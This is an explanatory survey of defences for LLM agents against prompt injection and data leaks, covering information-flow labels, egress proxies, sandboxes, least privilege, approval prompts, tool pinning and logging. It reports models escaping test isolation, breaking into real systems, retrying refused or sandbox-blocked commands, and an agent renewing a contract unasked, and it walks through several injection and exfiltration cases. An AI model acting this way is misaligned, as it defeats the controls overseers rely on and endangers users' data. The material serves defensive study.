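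AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore matched the test attacks exactly, but a company can't know in advance which fields real attacks will use.

One of the paper's test runs shows how this can go wrong. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed it because one amount looked too high, without reading the transactions' untrusted descriptions. The amounts counted as trusted because no test attack had used them. But the sender of a payment normally chooses its amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger the password change.

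FIDES and CaMeL also assume that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. The fake Postmark server would have passed a label check and then copied the email to the attacker. The changed tool description in the first WhatsApp demonstration would have reached the planning model as trusted text. SPA has an optional mode that hides installed tools' descriptions from the planning model. The model plans with imagined tools, and the system then tries to match them to real ones. About three-quarters of plans failed at the matching step, and even without label checks the agent completed only 14% of tasks.

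CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users must also specify and maintain its policies. This worries Willison, who still has trouble with such rules after two decades of working in application security. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. SPA's uniform rule is easier to audit than CaMeL's separate function for every tool, but it can't express exceptions as precisely.

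The second model also adds delay. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a task in which the quarantined model reads ten emails can take more than ten seconds. Reusing plans for common requests and extracting structured data with ordinary code could cut this by up to half.

### Harm within permitted flows

Even when data is labeled correctly, an attacker's text can still reach the user. In a test described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a user asked an agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel, then quoted the reviews to the user, including the attacker's recommendation. This counted as a successful attack in AgentDojo, but the policy allowed it because public reviews may be shown to the user.

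That case was harmless, but the supplier could use the same route to give the office assistant a false price, and the colleague would receive it in a message the policy allows. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A policy could require message contents to be trusted too, but then the assistant couldn't send anything based on the supplier's page.

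Links are more dangerous than false statements because the recipient's software may open them and send data out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore want to restrict the agent's final output as well as its tool calls. If the recipient is another agent, it should also receive the message's label, or it may treat untrusted text as trusted.

### The NSA's rule on forwarding parameters

The NSA recommends a much simpler rule of the same kind. Its guidance tells organisations to block or restrict forwarding parameters when the source of the data is "ambiguous or potentially user-supplied", because a component may misuse input meant for another, which can lead to failures or leaks.

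This trust check has only two labels, one for data with a known source and one for everything else. It has no reader sets, and the NSA doesn't specify how to label a value that a model derives from several sources. Developers could add such a check to an existing host without redesigning the agent, whereas CaMeL requires a separate planner and interpreter.

However, the wording fits the office assistant poorly. The rule would restrict the colleague's address because the user supplied it, even though CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as the most trustworthy input. The supplier's price is untrusted, but its source is not ambiguous because it comes from a known web page. The NSA is probably thinking of services whose users may be attackers, a reasonable concern for a company that runs a public tool server. For a personal assistant, it is more useful to ask whether someone other than the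 user could have written the value.

The rule is most useful as a default for data without labels. The Model Context Protocol has no standard way for a server to label its results, so a host will receive much of its data without a recorded trust level or list of permitted readers. The host could treat such data as untrusted and readable only by the current user. Alice's assistant could still summarise an unlabelled file for her, but would need her approval before sending the summary to HR.

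## Restricting where an agent can send data

Egress controls are rules, enforced outside the model, that limit which destinations and methods outbound traffic may use. They work even when data arrives without labels. A company can place them in its network, in the operating system, in the tool that sends the data, or in the program that displays the agent's reply.

### Default-deny rules and outgoing proxies

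Under a default-deny rule, a network blocks all outbound traffic except to destinations that an administrator has approved. A list of forbidden destinations does not block a new destination that an attacker sets up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Companies often enforce such a rule with a filtering proxy. The NSA names two open-source ones, Squid and tinyproxy, and advises organisations to specify both the addresses that may be contacted and the access methods. On the web, the main methods are GET, which retrieves a page, and POST, which submits data. Rules for the office assistant might look like this:

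| Destination | Method | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Price pages on the supplier's website | GET | Allow |
| The company's messaging service | POST | Allow |
| The model provider's service | POST | Allow |
| Anything else | Any | Block |

If hostile text on the supplier's page made the assistant contact an attacker's server, the last rule would block the request.

The NSA's advice is harder to follow when a website uses HTTPS, as most do, because HTTPS encrypts everything in a request except roughly the name of the site. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't check the page or the method, so the first rule would in practice allow any request to the supplier's site. To enforce the full rule, the company has to decrypt traffic at the proxy, which means installing its own certificate on every machine and trusting the proxy with whatever passes through, including passwords.

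Coding agents offer similar settings. Developers who turn on internet access for Codex can list the allowed domains and methods, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The settings screen shows an "Elevated Risk" label and an explanation of what the access changes.

### Data loss prevention

The NSA suggests data loss prevention (DLP) software as an alternative to the proxy. DLP typically searches outbound data for patterns such as card numbers or compares files with fingerprints of protected documents.

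The proxy and DLP catch different leaks. If the office assistant sent the whole contract to someone on the approved messaging service, the proxy would allow it, but DLP might stop it. The proxy would block a reworded summary of the contract sent to an unknown server, which DLP would probably miss. A company with sensitive documents therefore has good reason to use both, although the NSA joins them with "or".

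In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six agencies from five countries, including the NSA, recommend data loss prevention (DLP) tuned to the behaviour of AI agents, but they don't say how to tune it. Tuning it is presumably difficult partly because DLP alerts often depend on what is unusual for an employee. Opening 500 files in a minute would be suspicious for a person but could be routine for an agent.

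### Data zones and local servers

The NSA also suggests grouping tools into zones by the classification of the data they handle. Tools for public data, such as weather reports, go in one zone. Tools that reach health records, financial information or other sensitive material go in another, and the organisation controls access to them separately. Zones are coarser than data labels because the classification applies to a whole tool rather than to each value, but a company can set them up without redesigning its agents.

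Completely separate zones would prevent the office assistant from doing its job, which requires reading both a public page and a confidential contract. Allowing data to pass from the public zone to the private one, but not back, could solve this. An agent in the public zone, with no access to the contract, would fetch the supplier's page and pass on the price as a number. A second agent, in the private zone, would compare the price with the contract and could send data out only through a messaging service restricted to staff.

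Some tools don't fit in one zone. GitHub's server handles both public and private repositories, which is how the 2025 demonstration leaked data. A company would need separate connections for public and private repositories, each with narrower permissions.

The NSA says organisations should always prefer a local MCP server for private data. The operator of a remote server receives every argument the agent sends to it, whereas a local server can keep the data on the organisation's own machines. But a local server can still open its own network connections, and the fake Postmark server ran on its victims' machines. Running a server locally therefore helps only if the organisation also limits what it can contact.

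The model may also be remote, and Anthropic points out that the files Claude reads go to the model's provider whether or not the agent runs in a sandbox.

### The operating system sandbox

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running program. The NSA recommends isolating each tool this way and lists AppContainers on Windows and seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux as available mechanisms. If a server doesn't need sensitive files or internal networks, the organisation should explicitly deny it access to them while it runs.

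Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025, as InfoQ (2025) reported that November. It applies to shell commands, the typed instructions with which the agent runs other programs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the network part works as follows:

1. Claude Code starts the command, and any programs the command launches, with no direct route to the network.
2. The command can reach only a proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.
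3. The proxy compares the requested host with a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty.
4. If the host isn't on the list, the user normally decides whether to allow it. In a strict mode, the proxy refuses without asking.
5. If the host is on the list, the proxy looks up its numerical address and refuses the connection if it leads only back to the machine itself or to certain other local addresses.

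A separate part of the sandbox limits which files a command can change. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that neither part is enough on its own. An agent with an open network could send out the user's private keys. An agent that can change any file could alter the system to give itself network access.

By default, a sandboxed command can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys, so the network limit is the main protection for those files. Developers can block access to particular files or use a feature called masking, which gives the command a placeholder instead of the real password. The proxy substitutes the real password only in requests to approved hosts. If an injected command sent the placeholder elsewhere, the attacker would get nothing useful.

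Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. This figure measures convenience, not how many leaks the sandbox prevents. Fewer prompts may still improve security, since people then have more reason to read each one.

### What the Claude Code sandbox leaves out

As of October 2026, the sandbox was off by default and did not run directly on Windows. Claude's own web-fetching tool and MCP servers run outside it, and the list of allowed domains doesn't limit them. A local MCP server runs with the user's full access. Codex's sandbox has a similar gap, as Bolin explained. A developer can put everything behind one boundary by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox software.

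When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may try to run it again outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user approves the retry, a classifier model reviews it, or it runs without a prompt. So even though the sandbox's boundary is deterministic, the decision to run a command outside it may not be. Administrators can turn off these retries, and any company that relies on the sandbox to protect private data probably should.

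Anthropic's launch article claimed that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". The current documentation more accurately describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

### Checks inside the tool

A network rule can't distinguish a colleague from a stranger if both use the same messaging service. But the messaging tool receives the recipient's address as an argument, so ordinary code could compare it with the staff directory or with the people the user named before the tool sends a message. The code could also remove web addresses from the message unless they are on an approved list.

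Attachments are easier to check if the tool accepts only file identifiers, not contents copied by the model. The code can then look up the file and check whether the recipient may open it before sending it. This would stop the assistant from attaching the contract to a message for an outsider, but the model could still type the contract's terms into the message itself.

Anthropic's web version of Claude Code checks where the agent sends code through Git. The agent's sandbox never contains the real Git credentials, only a limited credential that works with a dedicated proxy. When the agent tries to push code, the proxy verifies the limited credential, the repository and the branch before it attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub. An agent hijacked by prompt injection therefore can't use this route to upload a company's code to a repository the attacker chooses.

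Checking the destination isn't always enough. In the 2025 GitHub demonstration, the private data went to the public repository the user had asked about. To catch this, a check would also have had to determine whether everyone who could read that repository was allowed to see what the agent was publishing.

### Links and images

A web address can contain data as well as a destination. When a program opens a link, it sends the address to the website's server, which commonly records it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can try to make a model request an address that includes private data, such as the user's email address or the title of a document. The user may not notice, because the application can send the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link. EchoLeak, the 2025 Copilot flaw, leaked data through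 a link. Limiting an agent to GET requests doesn't prevent such leaks, because the address itself can contain the data.

OpenAI sees two problems with letting an agent open only well-known websites. Many reputable sites automatically forward visitors to other sites, so a request to an approved site may end up somewhere else. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, and people may get used to clicking through them without thinking.

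OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is already public. It keeps an index of addresses found on public pages by a crawler, a program that explores the web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If an address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, OpenAI's software either prompts the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

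An address that the crawler found independently is much less likely to contain a user's secrets. The check doesn't have to recognise those secrets, which is its main advantage over DLP. It presumably works less well for legitimate addresses that are new or personal, such as a page behind a login. If the supplier gave each customer a private price page, the office assistant's user would probably get a warning.

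OpenAI calls its mechanism for detecting such transfers Safe Url. It also uses the mechanism for pages opened in its Atlas browser and for searches in deep research, a feature that consults many sources and writes a report. In some cases, Safe Url shows the user the information the agent is about to send and asks for confirmation.

OpenAI's check is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking data through a URL when it fetches something. It doesn't make the page trustworthy or stop hostile instructions on the page from influencing how the agent uses its other tools.

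### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off or limits many of ChatGPT's connections to the outside. It was initially for organisations such as businesses, schools and healthcare providers, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gives its effects as of December 2026:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
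|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images | None from the web |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks itself | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
| Files | No downloads, but ChatGPT can use files the user uploads |
| Codex | Network access unchanged |

Browsing relies on saved copies, so it sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. A saved copy can still contain hostile instructions. If the office assistant ran under these limits, it might read an old or false price, but it could not use the browser to send the contract to an attacker.

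Connected apps are the main remaining route. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and stops apps from making changes when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces that a company manages, it doesn't automatically disable every app. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI gives them a ranking:

| App action | Risk | OpenAI's reason |
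|---|---|---|
| Any action in an untrusted app | High | Administrators should enable only apps they trust |
| Making changes in a trusted app, with broad or uncertain visibility | High | An attacker may be able to see the change |
| Making changes in a trusted app, visible only to trusted people | Medium | The action still has side effects |
| Reading from a trusted app | Medium | The app can supply sensitive data but is a less likely way out |
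| Reading from an index the administrator manages | Medium | There are fewer live requests, but the index can expose sensitive data |

The ranking depends heavily on who can see the result of an action, which is a more useful test than the app's reputation alone. GitHub is reputable, but anyone can see a post in a public repository. Even a read request sends arguments to the app's operator, so an untrusted app can receive private data without changing anything.

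Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it appears to block exfiltration with mechanisms that don't rely on an AI's judgement. Willison added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI largely concedes this, saying in its February announcement that some network features carry risks the industry's safeguards haven't fully addressed, though it also said most users don't need the mode.

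Users who turn on Lockdown Mode can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI warns that some risk of leaks may remain even with the mode on, through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's article on its sandbox gives a figure for leaks prevented.

### Where outbound limits fail

A permitted service may host content from millions of unrelated people. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can enable exfiltration, because an attacker can have an account there too. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, gives the same warning about its own sandbox. Allowing only one repository would be safer than allowing the whole site, but a proxy can enforce that rule only if it can read the full request. Anthropic also cautions against giving an agent overly permissive credentials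 for an allowed domain.

Data can leak even through an approved tool. The six agencies note that tools may work outside the system's monitoring, so a compromised agent could use one to send data out unnoticed. They add that a malfunctioning tool could leak data by accident.

Encryption hides the contents of a request from any proxy that doesn't decrypt it. By default, Claude Code's proxy decides based on the hostname that the program supplies, and Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox could reach hosts outside the list. An experimental setting decrypts the traffic so that masking can work, but it doesn't inspect the contents for private data. Companies that need inspection have to provide their own proxy, which must then handle all the filtering.

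Rewording is a problem for DLP, as it is for keyword lists that scan incoming text. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) call wording-based filters against harmful prompts fragile. The same weakness should affect any DLP rule that looks for particular words or passages. An LLM may get past such a rule even without an attacker's help, because it routinely summarises and rephrases what it reads. For example, a message saying that the supplier now charges 8% more than the agreed price reveals something about the contract without quoting it.

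Allow lists also tend to grow. If a Claude Code user approves a new host and chooses not to be asked again, the host stays on the list in later sessions. Each approval may be reasonable at the time, but people may forget to remove the host after the project ends. The six agencies warn that incomplete or outdated lists can give agents more access than intended.

Companies can limit how much the list of allowed hosts grows. Claude Code lets administrators lock the list so developers can't add to it. In one of its more automatic modes, Claude names the extra hosts that a command needs, a classifier reviews them, and any approval lasts only while that command runs. This keeps the permanent list short, but it lets a model make the decision. A simpler option would be to give every entry an expiry date.

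### Verifying the isolation

By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting. Administrators can make the program exit instead. Anthropic's documentation lists commands for testing that the sandbox works. The user has to ask Claude to run them, because commands that the user types usually run outside the sandbox.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had relied largely on that configuration as its only layer of defence.

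Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The company now wants its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The NSA recommends that companies using MCP regularly scan their internal networks for servers with open connections to the internet.

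Checking the configuration can't reveal every weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. A configuration check would probably have missed the flaw, but a supervised escape attempt might have found it.

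## Permissions, user approval and logging

A proxy or sandbox limits which systems an agent can reach, but not what the agent may do inside them. For instance, an assistant that can reach the company's document store may need only one file in it.

### Least privilege

Under least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise limiting agents to the exact resources, operations and timeframes they need. They also recommend replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job ends, and giving each agent its own identity.

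OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes one way to issue credentials to agents. When a user requests work, the company's system issues a task token tied to that user and the running agent. The agent's software exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. Long-lived secrets stay in a credential manager, outside the model's context.

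The office assistant could receive one credential that opens only the supplier's contract and another that can message only the named colleague. Even if hostile text took over the model, it couldn't make the assistant open the payroll file or message a stranger. The system should set the scope of these credentials from the user's request before the model reads the supplier's page. Otherwise, the page can influence which file the model takes "the contract" to mean.

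Organisations often grant far more than this. The six agencies give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. The company checked the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all that access and can approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because they record every action under the trusted agent's identity.

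### Authorization for each call

A permission can also go out of date while an agent is running. In another example from the six agencies, a customer support agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that initial authorization after an attacker compromises its scheduling component. The agencies recommend that a central policy service check identity and authorization at every request.

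Before each call, the host would send this service the agent's identity, the task, the tool and the arguments. The service would apply the current rules and allow the call, refuse it or refer it to a person. If an administrator withdrew access to the contract at 10:05, a call at 10:06 would fail even if the agent had started work at 10:00. The drawbacks are presumably that every call would take longer and that a failure of the service could stop every agent in the company.

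The rules also have to cover the purpose of a call. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a lapsing software subscription and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The rules may allow both the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

Checking calls one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action that is acceptable in isolation can complete a workflow the user forbade. Opening the contract and sending a message are both ordinary calls for the office assistant, so the policy service can catch a harmful combination only if it keeps a record of what the agent has already read during the task.

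### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for such combinations. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

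The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta. By including changes of state, it also covers attacks that delete files or spend money without stealing anything. The office assistant has all three properties, so it needs either supervision or a narrower design:

| Property removed | How the assistant could work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | One session reads the page and passes a number to a fresh session, which opens the contract and sends the message | The price may be false |
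| B | The assistant sends the supplier's prices to the colleague, who checks the contract | Hostile text can change the message |
| C | The assistant reads both documents and drafts a message for the user to send | The user may send a bad draft without reading it |

Meta also accepts partial limits on the third property, such as a messaging tool that writes only to trusted recipients. For web requests, Meta suggests barring the agent from visiting URLs it has constructed itself. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, the assistant could fetch the page, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the contract.

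An agent with only two of the three properties can still do harm, although Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reports that a diagram accompanying the rule labelled every pair "Safe". An agent with A and C but no private data could post abuse in its user's name or send harmful requests to other people's websites. An agent with B and C that never reads untrusted text could delete a production database by mistake. Meta's article is more cautious than the label, stating that the rule addresses the worst consequences of prompt injection but does not replace least privilege, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

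The rule is therefore more useful for rejecting designs than for approving them. Many useful agents need all three properties, so much of their security depends on how well people supervise them.

### How carefully people review approval prompts

The six agencies want people to review actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records. They say system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise an injected instruction could lead the agent to decide that its next call needs no approval. But egress is a broad category that includes fetching the supplier's page, and an agent doing research might make dozens of such requests in an hour.

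Frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving" (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything they are shown.

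Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless.

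A classifier model reviewing the same commands blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval prompts with the classifier. Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that 11% of the commands would still have run. He also wants more independent verification of Anthropic's security claims.

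People did better in an independent study with fewer prompts and plainer wording. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Responses varied widely by action, with 30 of 34 people letting the agent phone the airport but only 7 letting it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may have reflected real preferences, since a user might welcome a call to confirm a flight.

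Another group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the excess actions, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but few people used them to decide anything in advance.

Poor approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't.

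OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For the office assistant, a useful approval prompt might show that the message contains contract terms, the recipient is outside the company, and the address came from the supplier's page. The host can only show this if it has tracked where the data came from. Even then, the reviewer approves the message only after the assistant has read the contract, and OpenAI warns that this approval doesn't prevent disclosure through another permitted path.

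### Tools that change after approval

Approving a tool has little value if its server can later replace it, as happened in the first WhatsApp demonstration. The usual remedy is pinning, in which the host stores a hash of each approved tool definition. If the definition changes, the host disables the tool until someone approves the new version.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines eight MCP products, including software kits, chat and coding applications and a security scanner. It checks whether they request approval again when a tool's input schema begins to accept more than before. It found no new request in six of them and couldn't determine the behaviour of the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor.

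Such changes occur in real servers. One update to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, let the agent choose which shell would interpret a command. Every old call still worked, so the update was compatible by the usual test, but a safety rule written for one shell might no longer hold. Across 604 releases of 39 servers, Ameur and colleagues found at least 76 changes that widened an argument affecting what a tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs.

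Their own system, SchemaCaps, tries to ask for approval only when a change gives the agent new power. It compares the values that the old and new schemas accept, and allows the new version without asking if it accepts no additional values. The next table shows how many new approvals each rule would have required for existing tools over the 21 months of releases.

| Rule | New approvals | Changes that pass without a question |
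|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | Behaviour behind an identical definition |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | The above, and new descriptions |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | The above, and schemas that accept nothing extra |

SchemaCaps would have missed the change in the WhatsApp case because it ignores tool descriptions, which is where the hostile text was. Pinning the whole definition would have caught it, so full pinning is the better choice for an agent with private data, even though users have to answer more questions. A company can spare its users those questions by having one person review each change for everyone. OpenAI similarly recommends blocking newly exposed actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

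Pinning can't help if a tool description was already hostile when the user approved it. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2025) combined integrity checks, a second model that vets descriptions, and simple rules at run time. Unsafe calls fell from as many as 36% of trials to 15%, still a high rate for an agent that can send email.

A server can also change its behaviour without changing its definition. *ProbeID* (2026) detects such changes by repeating fixed test calls and comparing the responses. In an evaluation on 16 tasks, the method reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. Harmless tools can fail this check, though, because a tool that reports current conditions is supposed to give new answers. A hostile server might also recognise the test calls and return correct results for them.

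A server can also move to a different host while keeping its name. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of an MCP registry, found that 4.2% of servers with more than one version had changed hosts, and that the registry had no way to notify installed clients of the move. It recommends asking for consent again when the host changes.

### Seven clients compared

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven MCP clients handled hostile tool descriptions in November 2025. The researchers connected each client to a malicious server on an isolated machine and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. The four attacks tried to read private files, record the user's activity, show a deceptive link and run a remote script. They rated each result "safe" if the client prevented the attack,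 "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it succeeded undetected.

| Client | Safe / partial / unsafe | Checks descriptions | Shows parameters | Keeps an audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 / 1 / 0 | No | Partly | Partly |
| Cline | 3 / 0 / 1 | Partly | Well | Yes |
| Continue | 3 / 1 / 0 | No | Partly | Partly |
| Gemini CLI | 3 / 1 / 0 | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
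| Claude Code | 3 / 1 / 0 | No | Partly | Unknown |
| Langflow | 1 / 3 / 0 | No | Poorly | No |
| Cursor | 0 / 0 / 4 | No | Poorly | No |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. No client systematically checked descriptions before passing them to the model, and five did not check them at all. Most of the protection came from other sources. Claude Desktop was safe mainly because its model refused the instructions, and two command-line clients passed the link test because a terminal can't display a disguised link.

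Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the model, since most of the clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their evidence is limited because Cursor, which did worst, ran on its default selection of several models, so the model could explain part of its result. They also leave out Claude Desktop's one partial result when they conclude that attacks on it succeeded 0% of the time. All seven clients have since changed, so the ranking may no longer hold.

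The study supports the concern about approval prompts. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every parameter of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. They could therefore approve a call without seeing the stolen data in it.

### What to log

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. OpenAI adds the task, the destination, any approvals and the actual effect of the action. A simplified log of an attack on the office assistant might look like this:

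| Task | Call | Main parameter | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 418 | Fetch page | Supplier's price page | Allow | Hash of page |
| 418 | Open file | Supplier contract | Allow | Hash of contract |
| 418 | Send message | Address outside the company | User approves | Delivered |

Each row could pass for normal work on its own. The shared task number links the rows, which together show that the assistant read outside text, opened a confidential file and then wrote to a stranger.

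An investigator needs a copy of the supplier's page to prove that the address came from it. The hash can confirm that a saved copy is the one the assistant read, but nobody can reconstruct the page from its hash, and the attacker may have changed the live version since. A company therefore has to keep at least some outputs in full and restrict access to them more tightly than to the rest of the log.

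Full copies make logs large, and the six agencies observe that agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract meaningful information. Full copies also create a second store of private data that an attacker could exploit. Cursor's saved histories, for example, contained working credentials. OpenAI advises minimising or redacting sensitive content, because prompts and context can create privacy obligations.

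Logs also need protection from the agent. The six agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a production system with a hash-chained log, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one. Altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.

An investigator may read the log only after the agent has sent out a confidential contract. Automatic alerts can shorten the delay, for instance by pausing a task when the agent opens a confidential file and then messages an outsider. OpenAI explains that the response then has two parts, stopping the agent and revoking its credentials. Stopping the agent may leave its credentials valid in other services, and revoking them does not stop work already under way.

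### Signed messages

MCP relies on encrypted connections to protect messages in transit and has no built-in message signatures. The NSA suggests adding them. A server would sign each message with a private key, and the recipient would check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since, even if it passed through several proxies or agents.

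An attacker could still record a signed message and send it again. The NSA therefore recommends adding an expiry time and replay protection, such as a unique number that the recipient accepts only once. If someone resent a signed payment request, the recipient would recognise the number and refuse to pay twice.

Signing would make it harder to impersonate the server that fetches the supplier's page, but the page could still be unsafe to read, because a legitimate server would sign hostile text just as it signs a genuine price list. In the 2025 GitHub demonstration, the issue that took over the agent came from GitHub's own server, so a signature on it would have been valid.

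## How AI companies combine the layers and what they have measured

A valid signature doesn't make a page safe to read, and each of the other controls has gaps too. AI companies therefore layer several controls, so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next. Some layers are training or prompt instructions for the main model, others are separate models that check text or actions, and the rest are ordinary code. Hostile wording can mislead any model, while code fails only when its rules or inputs are wrong.

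### Four published designs

| Company | In the main model | Separate models | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Chrome's agent) | Training on known attacks, spotlighting | Injection classifier, check on proposed actions | Enforcement of site limits, public-address check, list of sensitive sites |
| Microsoft (365 Copilot and research) | Spotlighting | Injection classifier | Link filter, FIDES label checks |
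| OpenAI (Codex and ChatGPT) | Training on generated attacks, confirmation policy | Auto-review, monitoring | Sandbox, Safe Url, Lockdown Mode |
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Resistance to injected instructions | Command classifier | Sandbox and network proxy |

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a second stack, for the Gemini app, with five defences on top of the model's training. First, classifiers look for injections in content. Second, the app adds reminders to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Third, it removes risky formatting and suspicious links from the model's reply, to guard against leaks like EchoLeak. The last two defences ask the user to confirm certain actions and notify the user when the app has dealt with a threat.

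Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar but shorter chain of defenses in 2025: an injection classifier checked incoming content, and a link filter checked outgoing content. Spotlighting would be applied between the two, in the prompt. FIDES checks labels just before a tool call takes effect.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* names four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in more detail how these apply to an agent. OpenAI trained the model against injections, and the model's instructions include a confirmation policy that lists when it must stop and ask the user, for example before some purchases and messages. In Codex, commands normally run in the sandbox. If a command needs to run outside it, a second model called Auto-review judges whether the command is safe and can block it. OpenAI also monitors all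 of Astra's tool use for signs of misbehavior.

A model can work around such a check even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI tested what its models did after Auto-review refused an action. Astra never tried to get past the refusal in these tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a deliberately poor configuration.

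In Claude Code, the model proposes a command, and a classifier reviews it in the default auto mode. If the user has turned on the sandbox, it limits what the command can reach, but it doesn't apply to tools from MCP servers.

### One request through Chrome's agent

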